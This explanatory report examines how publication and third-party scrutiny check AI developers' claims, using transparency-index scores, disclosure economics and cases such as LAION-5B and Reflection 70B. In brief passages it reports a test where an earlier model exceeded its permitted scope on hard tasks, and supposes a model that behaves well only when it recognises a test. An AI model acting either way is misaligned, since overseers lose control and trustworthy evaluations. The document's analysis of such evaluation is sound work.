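# Research openness and outside scrutiny as checks on AI developers' claims

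## What do AI developers claim, and how much do they publish?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, make claims about what their models can do, how they trained them and how safe they are. Customers, governments and researchers rely on those claims, but the developer usually holds the evidence that would show whether a claim is true. Research openness and third-party scrutiny can both act as checks on developers. Research openness means publishing the methods, data, code or results behind a model so that anyone may examine them. Third-party scrutiny means that people who do not work for a developer examine its models or practices, whether or not the material is public.

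### How developers train, test and release a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the model learns in training. The developer first gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. Later stages, together called post-training, use written examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to make the model follow instructions and decline certain requests. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in its training. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model.

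Before release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and score it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. The developer then either offers the model only through its own service (a closed model) or posts the weights for download (an open-weight model). Large developers often publish a system card with a major release, reporting the model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much more space to alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, than to data and training. The chapter on data and training begins on page 6 and the next chapter begins on page 7, while the alignment chapter runs from page 20 to page 43 and includes results from two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research.

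### Five kinds of claim

Claims about ability get the most publicity. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To check that figure, an outsider would need the problems, the model's answers and the number of attempts allowed. They would also need to search the training data for contamination, meaning test questions in the data that inflate the score. The benchmark's owner has the problems, but only OpenAI has the training data. Some ability claims are easier to check. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formalised proof is code that a computer can check step by step, so anyone with the file could confirm the proof, though they would have to rely on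 Anthropic's own logs to confirm the time.

Developers also describe their training methods and data. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated in 2024 that it had used a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of company disclosures, repeats this figure. AI21 Labs has the dataset and the training logs, which would show whether the figure is correct. If a developer rents its processors, the cloud company can confirm how much computing the developer used, which puts a rough limit on how much text it could have processed, but the cloud company cannot confirm what the text was.

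At the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI also reported results from a safety test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, according to OpenAI, against 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and announced the result, so it holds everything a checker would want: the tasks, the transcripts, the rule for counting a violation and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, while zero in 2,000 runs is compatible with a rate of at most about 0.15% (both at 95% confidence).

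Other safety claims are judgements that logs can't settle. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty". To check it, an outsider would need the test results, Anthropic's reasoning and knowledge of the subject.

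Internal safeguards are the precautions a developer takes inside the company. Google, for example, told Wan and colleagues that it may release a model in stages, starting with internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small share of users, and that it does extra testing before people under 18 get a product. Launch records, access logs and interviews with staff would show whether this happens, but Google controls access to all of them, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about it from the finished model. It is similarly hard for outsiders to check whether a developer protects its model weights against theft. According to an earlier count cited by Wan and colleagues, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to take such security measures had published nothing about them by the end of 2024.

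Finally, developers report incidents. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed misuse of its models that it had disrupted. One case was a domestic surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic has the account records and the conversations, but people in Mali would have to supply other facts, such as whether the system ever ran and whether it stopped. Confirming every case in such a report would still not reveal which cases the developer had left out.

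### Steps of access

How many of these claims an outsider can check depends on the access the developer gives. From least to most, the usual steps are:

1. A press statement or launch post. The outsider gets the developer's conclusion and can compare it with other public facts, but has no data to work with.
2. A paper or system card. This adds methods and results, so a reader can look for mistakes in the argument and may be able to attempt a replication, an independent repeat of the work. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through its system card chapter by chapter and accused the company of gaslighting readers on one category of autonomy risk.
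3. Black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, and nothing more. Testers can rerun benchmarks and hunt for failures. They test whatever version the developer serves them, however. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, and Anthropic offers it to the public only with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An ordinary customer cannot measure what it does without them.
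4. Open weights. Anyone can download the model, alter it and inspect its internal activity (white-box access), and the developer cannot change the copy or watch the tests. The training data and code may stay private.
5. Open data and code. Researchers can now search the data for benchmark questions or personal information and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code for a national model.
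6. Entry to the company. Outsiders see internal systems and documents and talk to staff, as in the embedded assessments that some developers now allow. The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Each of the first five steps makes something public. Letting outsiders into the company may not, since visitors often see confidential material and the public gets only their report. But it is the only step that lets outsiders check claims about internal safeguards and unreported incidents. Publishing weights, data and code would do little to test those claims.

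Publication, scrutiny and verification are easily confused. Publication is the developer's act of making something available. Scrutiny is what outsiders do with the material or access they have. Verification means establishing whether a particular claim is true from evidence that the claimant did not select. The release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 involved some of each. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with sections on training data, internal deployment and safeguards. On the same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published its own scores in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra. This scrutiny of a closed model provides good evidence that the new model beats the old one on those tests, but no evidence about OpenAI's training data or safeguards.

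### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the most systematic measure of what developers publish, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and effects. For example, one indicator is whether the developer discloses the amount of computing used in the final training run, and another is whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

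Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven sent reports on their main model. The team used public information and help from an AI agent to write reports for six more companies that it considered too important to omit. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

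| Company | Model | Open weights? | Score, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | new |
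| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | new |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | new |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | new |

A company earns a point in the index for disclosing something. Scoring doesn't include checking the disclosure against the company's records, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. On some indicators, a company can also score by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the team had to write, partly because companies can add facts that the team couldn't find by searching. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI might have scored somewhat higher if they had taken part from the start.

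Companies disclose the least about their training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has access to it, and whether others could rebuild it. The average company scored 15% on these, and eight of the 13 scored zero. The averages were 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power, 29% for the model's impact and 31% for how the company acquired its data. Only IBM and Writer stated what their models had cost to build; IBM put Granite 3 8B at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Companies disclosed far more about acceptable-use policies (69%) and protections for businesses that build on the model (75%).

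Twelve of the 13 companies published scores for their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to reproduce them. Four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM did so in a way others could reproduce. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so the published information did not let outsiders rule out contamination for any of the 13 models.

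Developers give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the indicators was proprietary. Google argued that disclosing details of its data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that exact computing figures could help rivals and "bad actors" work out its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that publishing risks may invite legal claims from people harmed by a model. These pressures are real, but they don't fully explain what companies withhold. IBM scored on every upstream indicator while Mistral and Midjourney scored on none, which looks more like a difference in company policy than an obstacle common to the industry.

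### How far transparency fell between 2024 and 2025

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, which the team's paper gives as 40 and its website as 41. The 2024 and 2025 averages measure different things. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as the year before. For 2025, the team wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left nine unchanged. It also made several indicators stricter. For instance, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for.

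The set of companies changed as well. Four of the 13 companies scored in 2025 were new and averaged under 22; without them, the 2025 average would be 49. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, from about 55, and the five that dropped out after 2024 had scored higher than those nine. So about two thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. The stricter questions must account for some of the rest, though nobody has worked out how much.

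Several companies did become less transparent, and individual disclosures show this better than the averages do. AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta described Llama 2's permitted and prohibited behaviours in a technical report, but released no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. IBM and Writer became more transparent, and their scores rose even though the test was harder.

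No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the latest scores are for models that developers have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about data to improve because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. California has a similar law. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that such summaries will do much for accountability unless developers also disclose how and why they chose the data.

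### Open weights without open methods

A company can release its model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model. The five open-weight developers in the index scored 50 on average and the eight closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are much better known for open models, yet they averaged 30, below the closed developers. Writer keeps its weights private and came second overall. On the properties of their training data, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each scored one point out of five, for disclosing the data's size, and AI21 Labs scored none. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that others could use to train and run its model.

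Later surveys of individual models show the same pattern. In a comparison included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only two models, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any points for disclosing the data used in the first and largest stage of training. The report also notes that over 90% of notable industry models in 2025 came without training code. Mozilla examined sixteen prominent open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires of open-source AI. A researcher who downloads one of these models can measure what it does and study how it works inside, but cannot search its training data for a benchmark's questions if it scores suspiciously well.

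## Why might publication catch errors that trust in one developer would miss?

A developer that tests its own model also sells it, so a bad result costs it money. This conflict of interest can distort the public record without anyone lying. For example, a company can run ten tests and publish only the six that went well. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose less about risks than about abilities, and they point out that good ability scores help to sell a model. None of the 13 companies they scored published evidence about its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce.

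Honest staff can miss errors too, because the people who test a model often share the assumptions of the people who built it. Suppose a team believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. The team will design safety tests that depend on this belief, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass them all. Colleagues who review the results probably share the belief, but a researcher from another laboratory might not, and might think to disguise the tests.

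Even when staff do find a problem, managers decide who else hears about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives examples from older industries. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but ran campaigns to undermine those findings. The report doesn't suggest that AI companies have the same motives, but the examples show that a company can have accurate findings for decades without the public learning of them.

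Publication brings in readers who have different assumptions and no stake in the sale, and they can find mistakes in the published tests. It does less about selective reporting, because the developer still chooses what to publish and readers usually can't find the tests it left out.

### Merton's scientists and Kerckhoffs's ciphers

The idea that outsiders should check a claim is much older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists shared: judging a claim by the evidence rather than by who makes it, treating findings as common property, working disinterestedly, and practising "organized skepticism", which means withholding judgement until they have examined the evidence. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the norm of common property.

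Merton believed that fraud was almost absent from science. He saw no good evidence that scientists were more moral than other people, and thought a better explanation was that fellow experts could test their results, which put scientists under "rigorous policing". However, he gave no count of frauds, and undetected fraud would not be in the record. His explanation of why scrutiny should keep people honest is more convincing than his claim about how well it had worked.

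According to Merton, this policing works because scientists answer mainly to other experts. When their main audience is the public, which often can't tell a sound claim from a spurious one, they have more reason to evade the norms. But AI developers announce their results to customers and investors at least as much as to other researchers. They also treat much of their research as private property, which Merton thought incompatible with the scientific norm of sharing.

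Cryptographers arrived at a similar principle for practical reasons. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must remain safe if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which the correspondents can change whenever they like, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to give its code tables and devices to many people and may lose them in any battle.

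Kerckhoffs had also seen experts trust weak ciphers that few people had tested. He was astonished that French experts were recommending systems for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away, and a staff officer read it within a few hours without the key. Kerckhoffs blamed the experts' overconfidence partly on the lack of any serious published work on codebreaking. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* quotes the historian David Kahn as saying that a great many intelligent people have wrongly believed they could invent an unbreakable cipher.

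Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the enemy already knows the system. The principle doesn't require publication, but modern cryptographers publish their designs so that others can attack them before anyone relies on them. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through an open contest in which rival teams tried to break one another's entries. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a cipher's designer can publish everything except a short key, while an AI developer has no equally clear line between what is safe to publish and what is not.

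### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

A short calculation shows why many weak checkers can outperform one strong one. Suppose that n people check a published result independently, and that each has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. Each person misses it with chance 1 − p, so all of them miss it with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

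If each checker independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, five checkers have a 41% chance of finding it and 20 have an 88% chance. Those 20 checkers do better than a single expert who catches 80% of flaws.

The chance of catching a flaw depends heavily on what the developer published. If half of all flaws are invisible in the published material, perhaps because they are in training data that the developer kept private, the chance falls from 0.88 to 0.44. Having 40 checkers would raise it only to 0.49, and no number of checkers could raise it above 0.5. Publishing the missing material would bring it back to 0.88 without more checkers.

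The formula also counts only people who check the result. Most people who open a technical report want to use the result and have no reason to spend weeks looking for flaws in it. If only two of the 20 readers check, the chance of finding the flaw is 0.19, and if half of all flaws are also invisible, it is below 0.10.

Shared assumptions cause a similar problem but are harder to notice. Suppose that each of the 20 checkers still finds 10% of flaws on average, but they all learned the same methods and use the same testing software. Those methods can reveal only a fifth of the flaws, and each checker has a 50% chance of finding any flaw in that fifth. Together they will almost certainly find all of that fifth and none of the rest, so the chance that at least one of them catches a given flaw is 20% instead of 88%. Another checker with the same training would add almost nothing, but one with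 a different method could add a lot.

### When a lie stops paying

Checking can also prevent false claims that nobody would otherwise have caught. A lie costs a developer more than it gains when

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

The penalty for a false safety claim includes any harm the developer suffers from being caught, such as fines, lost sales and staff departures. Suppose the claim would bring in $10 million and outsiders are as likely to detect it as they are to find an ordinary flaw. To deter the developer, the penalty must then be at least $10 million divided by the chance of detection.

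| Who checks, and what they can see | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $10 million lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent checkers, everything visible | 0.88 | $11 million |
| 20 independent checkers, half of flaws visible | 0.44 | $23 million |
| 20 checkers with the same blind spots | 0.20 | $50 million |
| 2 independent checkers, everything visible | 0.19 | $53 million |
| 2 independent checkers, half of flaws visible | 0.10 | $105 million |

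Outside scrutiny can deter a developer from lying even if outsiders examine only a few claims, as long as the developer can't predict which ones. The effect depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught, so a company that is confident nobody will look may lie even when detection is likely. Deterrence doesn't directly prevent honest mistakes, though fear of embarrassment may make staff more careful.

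Delay also weakens deterrence. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 tobacco manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and that the main lawsuits ended in a settlement in 1998. The settlement cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years, but at an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in 44 years is worth only about 12 cents today. The executives who chose to mislead the public in the 1950s could also expect to retire long before anyone paid.

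### Why silence should look bad

A developer could try to avoid outside scrutiny by publishing nothing. In 1981, two economists separately showed that this kind of silence fails under certain conditions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague or stay silent. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

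The same reasoning applies to developers whose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a test that anyone can verify. If none of them published a score, customers would assume that each model was average and value it at 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would have scores from 0 to 50, so customers would value their models at 25, and everyone above 25 would publish. In the next round, everyone above 12.5 would publish. After ten rounds, only developers with scores below 0.1 would still be silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

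Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If real markets worked this way, a law against lying would make disclosure requirements unnecessary.

It does not describe AI developers, most of which don't disclose their training data. Either disclosure has some disadvantage for them or their customers don't take silence as a bad sign, and there are reasons to believe both.

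### Why developers stay silent anyway

Publishing some information can help rivals or invite lawsuits. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explains selective disclosure by companies whose managers hold such information. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that publishing lowers a developer's value by 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 would be left with 10 after publishing. If everyone below 20 stays silent, customers value silent developers' models at the average of that group, also 10. So 20 is the cut-off, and only developers above it publish. The cut-off is always twice the loss from publishing, so nobody publishes once that loss reaches 50.

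Developers may withhold results even when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep back facts whose release would not reduce the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any information to release. Suppose that 75 of 100 developers have run a safety test and 25 have not, and that customers can't tell which are which. The 25 that never ran it have nothing to publish, and their models would score 50 on average. Of the 75 that did, the third with scores below 33.3 can hide among them:

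- 25 developers are silent because they have no result, and their average is 50.
- 25 developers are silent because their result is bad, and their average is 16.7.
- Customers therefore value all 50 silent developers' models at 33.3.

A developer with a score of 30 gains by staying silent, while one with a score of 35 gains by publishing, so the unravelling stops there. Milgrom acknowledged this limit on his result, which assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". AI developers' customers rarely can, because they don't know which tests a company ran, how many times it ran them or which checkpoints it used.

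In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information. This suggests that even limited scrutiny of AI developers could help. If an outsider could confirm only which tests a developer had run, without seeing any scores, the developer would find it harder to withhold bad results by implying that it had never run the tests.

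Customers' limited attention also helps a developer to be selective. In another version of Milgrom's sales example, the salesman has many facts but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer should infer that the missing facts are no better than the worst one presented. By the same logic, a customer who reads six benchmark scores in a launch post should assume that the developer's unpublished scores were no better than the lowest published one.

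*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a simple game. Senders could reveal or withhold information, and receivers had to guess what it was. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers of AI developers seldom get such feedback, since they may never learn what a company left out.

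Outside scrutiny could even reduce what developers volunteer. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is burdensome, better outside information can leave the audience worse off, because those with the evidence reveal less of it. When concealment is penalised instead, the effect can reverse, and one source's disclosures can encourage another's. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, also find that public information can lead companies to disclose more. There is therefore no general theoretical answer, but these results favour penalties for concealment over simply hoping that independent testing will persuade developers to disclose more.

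### The case for trusting the developer

Relying on the developer has advantages. Bommasani and colleagues, who argue for independent checks, accept that AI companies have the fullest information about their own models' abilities and risks. Staff can read the training logs, compare checkpoints and talk to the person who wrote the code. If this access gives each of them a 50% chance of finding a flaw, three of them working independently have about an 88% chance of finding it, the same as 20 independent outsiders with a 10% chance each.

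Staff can also delay a release, retrain the model or drop a feature before anyone is harmed, whereas most outsiders start work once the public is using the model. A late discovery may be of little use for an open-weight model, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Staff can study material that would be dangerous to publish, and some developers have reported failings that no outsider had found.

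Outsiders also make mistakes. If 20 independent checkers each have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound result, the chance of at least one false report is 64%. Someone then has to work out whether the reported flaw is real, and a rival or publicity-seeking researcher may have little interest in withdrawing the report. A developer that answers every report has less time for the serious ones.

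The economic argument for trust rests on reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave this argument its standard form. In that model, as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), customers pay more than a good product costs to make, and sellers keep quality high to protect those future profits. Suppose a developer earns an extra $20 million a year because customers trust it. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $200 million today. The developer would be foolish to risk it to save $100 million on safety work if customers were sure to find out.

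Suppose a fault would lose a developer $200 million if customers found out about it. If the chance that they find out is only 40%, the expected loss is $80 million, and the developer saves money by skipping any preventive work that costs more than that. Reputation is therefore a good reason to trust a developer about faults that customers will notice, such as a coding model that writes broken programs. It is a much weaker reason to trust claims about contamination, or about a safeguard that fails once in a million conversations. Outside scrutiny makes discovery more likely, which strengthens the developer's incentive to do the work, so the argument from reputation partly depends on outside checks.

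Warranties, which Grossman also studied, similarly work only when everyone can see a failure and knows whose product caused it. A buyer who can't judge how well a manufacturer built a car can still see whether it breaks down. A promise to pay in full for any breakdown protects the buyer whether the car is good or bad, so in Grossman's model buyers suspect a seller who offers less of trying to mislead them. An AI developer could make the same kind of promise for some failures, but not easily for a harm that is slow, spread over many people or hard to trace to one model.

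Trust and publication also work well together. If a developer's staff catch 80% of flaws, and outsiders working independently catch 88% of the rest, about 2% of all flaws go undetected instead of 20%. The gain is smaller if the outsiders have the same blind spots as the staff, or see only the material the staff checked most carefully.

### Heartbleed and the "many eyes" argument

Open-source programmers have long made a version of the detection argument. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the late 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Anyone could read the code of this free program, which a large part of the internet depended on to encrypt traffic.

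The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL's code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive that character followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the secret keys that protected the site.

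A volunteer contributed the feature, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it and missed the error. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012. When the flaw became public in April 2014, it affected around half a million websites. The fix took a few lines of code.

By the detection formula, 20 independent checkers who each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw would all miss it only 12% of the time, while two would both miss it 81% of the time. OpenSSL had far more than 20 users who could read its code, but very few had reason to. The foundation that supported it was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on the code full time. Companies that relied on OpenSSL could reasonably assume that someone else had checked it. One famous failure can't show how often public code hides serious flaws, but it does show that many people being able to read code is no evidence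 that many have read it.

Openness still played a part in the discovery. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw while going through the code line by line, which he could not have done if OpenSSL had kept the code private. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the same flaw within days, while trying out their own testing software. Their method needed only a running copy of the program and might have worked on closed software too. In both cases, employers paid the finders to look for flaws.

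Less than three weeks after the announcement, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other large companies agreed to fund work on OpenSSL and similar projects. The code had been public all along, and the companies added money for people to check it.

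## What have outsiders caught when methods, data or weights were published?

The engineers who found Heartbleed could examine the program itself. AI developers may release training data, weights, code, a description of a method or only the results. What they released has heavily affected which faults outsiders have found and how quickly.

### LAION-5B's training data

In March 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to images, with their captions. Developers can download the pictures and train image generators on them. Stability AI, which helped pay for the list, used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

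Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the list for child sexual abuse images in September 2023, according to *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). US law bars most institutions from viewing such material, even to confirm what it is, so the team used other methods, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

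LAION had published its software's estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe, and Thiel used these estimates to decide which links to test. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, then reduced each image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when the image is resized or recompressed, and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes, a second kind of fingerprint, matched only exact copies. Neither method could find an image that no authority had yet catalogued, so Thiel also searched for entries that closely resembled the known ones and sent the candidates to outside organisations for confirmation.

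The report appeared on 20 December 2023, 21 months after LAION released the list. Thiel had flagged 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out that the true number was probably higher, since the team had tested only a subset of the files.

LAION took its datasets offline. The Stanford team also asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it. Fortune (2023) quotes Thiel urging websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Runway removed that version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, and LAION released a cleaned list the same month. Neither step could remove copies that people had already downloaded.

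LAION's leaders had known that the datasets might contain abuse images. 404 Media found messages on the organisation's public chat server in which they discussed the possibility. In one exchange, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a LAION representative wrote that the team had tried to remove such material but could not guarantee that it was all gone. Abeba Birhane and two colleagues, all from outside LAION, had also warned in October 2021 that its earlier, smaller dataset contained pornography, racist slurs and images of rape.

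Stanford could find the images because the dataset was public, but that also meant other people could download the links. Closed datasets may contain similar images without anyone outside knowing. OpenAI never released the images it used to train DALL-E 3, so outsiders could not run Thiel's search on them.

### Reflection 70B's weights

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's best open-weight model. He said it was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training to notice and correct its own mistakes. Its reported scores included 89.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

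Because Shumer had posted the weights, anyone with enough computing power could rerun the tests. Artificial Analysis did so and reported two days later that the model did about as well on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B, and clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Users of a Reddit forum compared the model's weights with those of both Llama models. Extra training usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights should be close to its parent's. These were much closer to Llama 3's than to Llama 3.1's, which suggested that Shumer had named the wrong parent.

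Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and gave some testers access to a private version. It scored better, but the testers could no longer tell which model they were testing. Some users reported that its answers resembled those of Anthropic's Claude and that the word "Claude" disappeared from its replies. These reports suggested that the service was using Claude but couldn't prove it, since whoever ran the service could change the model behind it at any time.

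In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published the data, the evaluation code and a new set of scores. Most of the new scores were close to the original ones, but GSM8K fell to 95.2% and MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. He blamed a bug in the original evaluation code and denied having used Claude. The first upload did not support the claims, but it is still unclear whether anyone intended to deceive.

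### What Qwen models had already learned

The next case involved a line of research that many laboratories were pursuing in early 2025, training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program grades the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Dozens of papers reported large gains in mathematics, and many of them relied on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which anyone could download.

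In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested whether the grading mattered. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 problems from MATH, then trained separate copies that differed only in what earned a reward. They rewarded one copy for correct answers, another for matching an incorrect answer key, and another at random.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
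|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer from a faulty key | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, even though random rewards can't teach a model any mathematics. When they tried the same rewards on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, most of the meaningless ones barely raised scores or lowered them. A researcher who had tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with a gain that almost any training would have produced.

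Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing out a small computer program, which it can't run. Its answers are more accurate when it writes one. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with meaningless rewards. The training algorithm limits how much any one update can change the model, and with random rewards that limit happens to reinforce whatever the model already tends to do.

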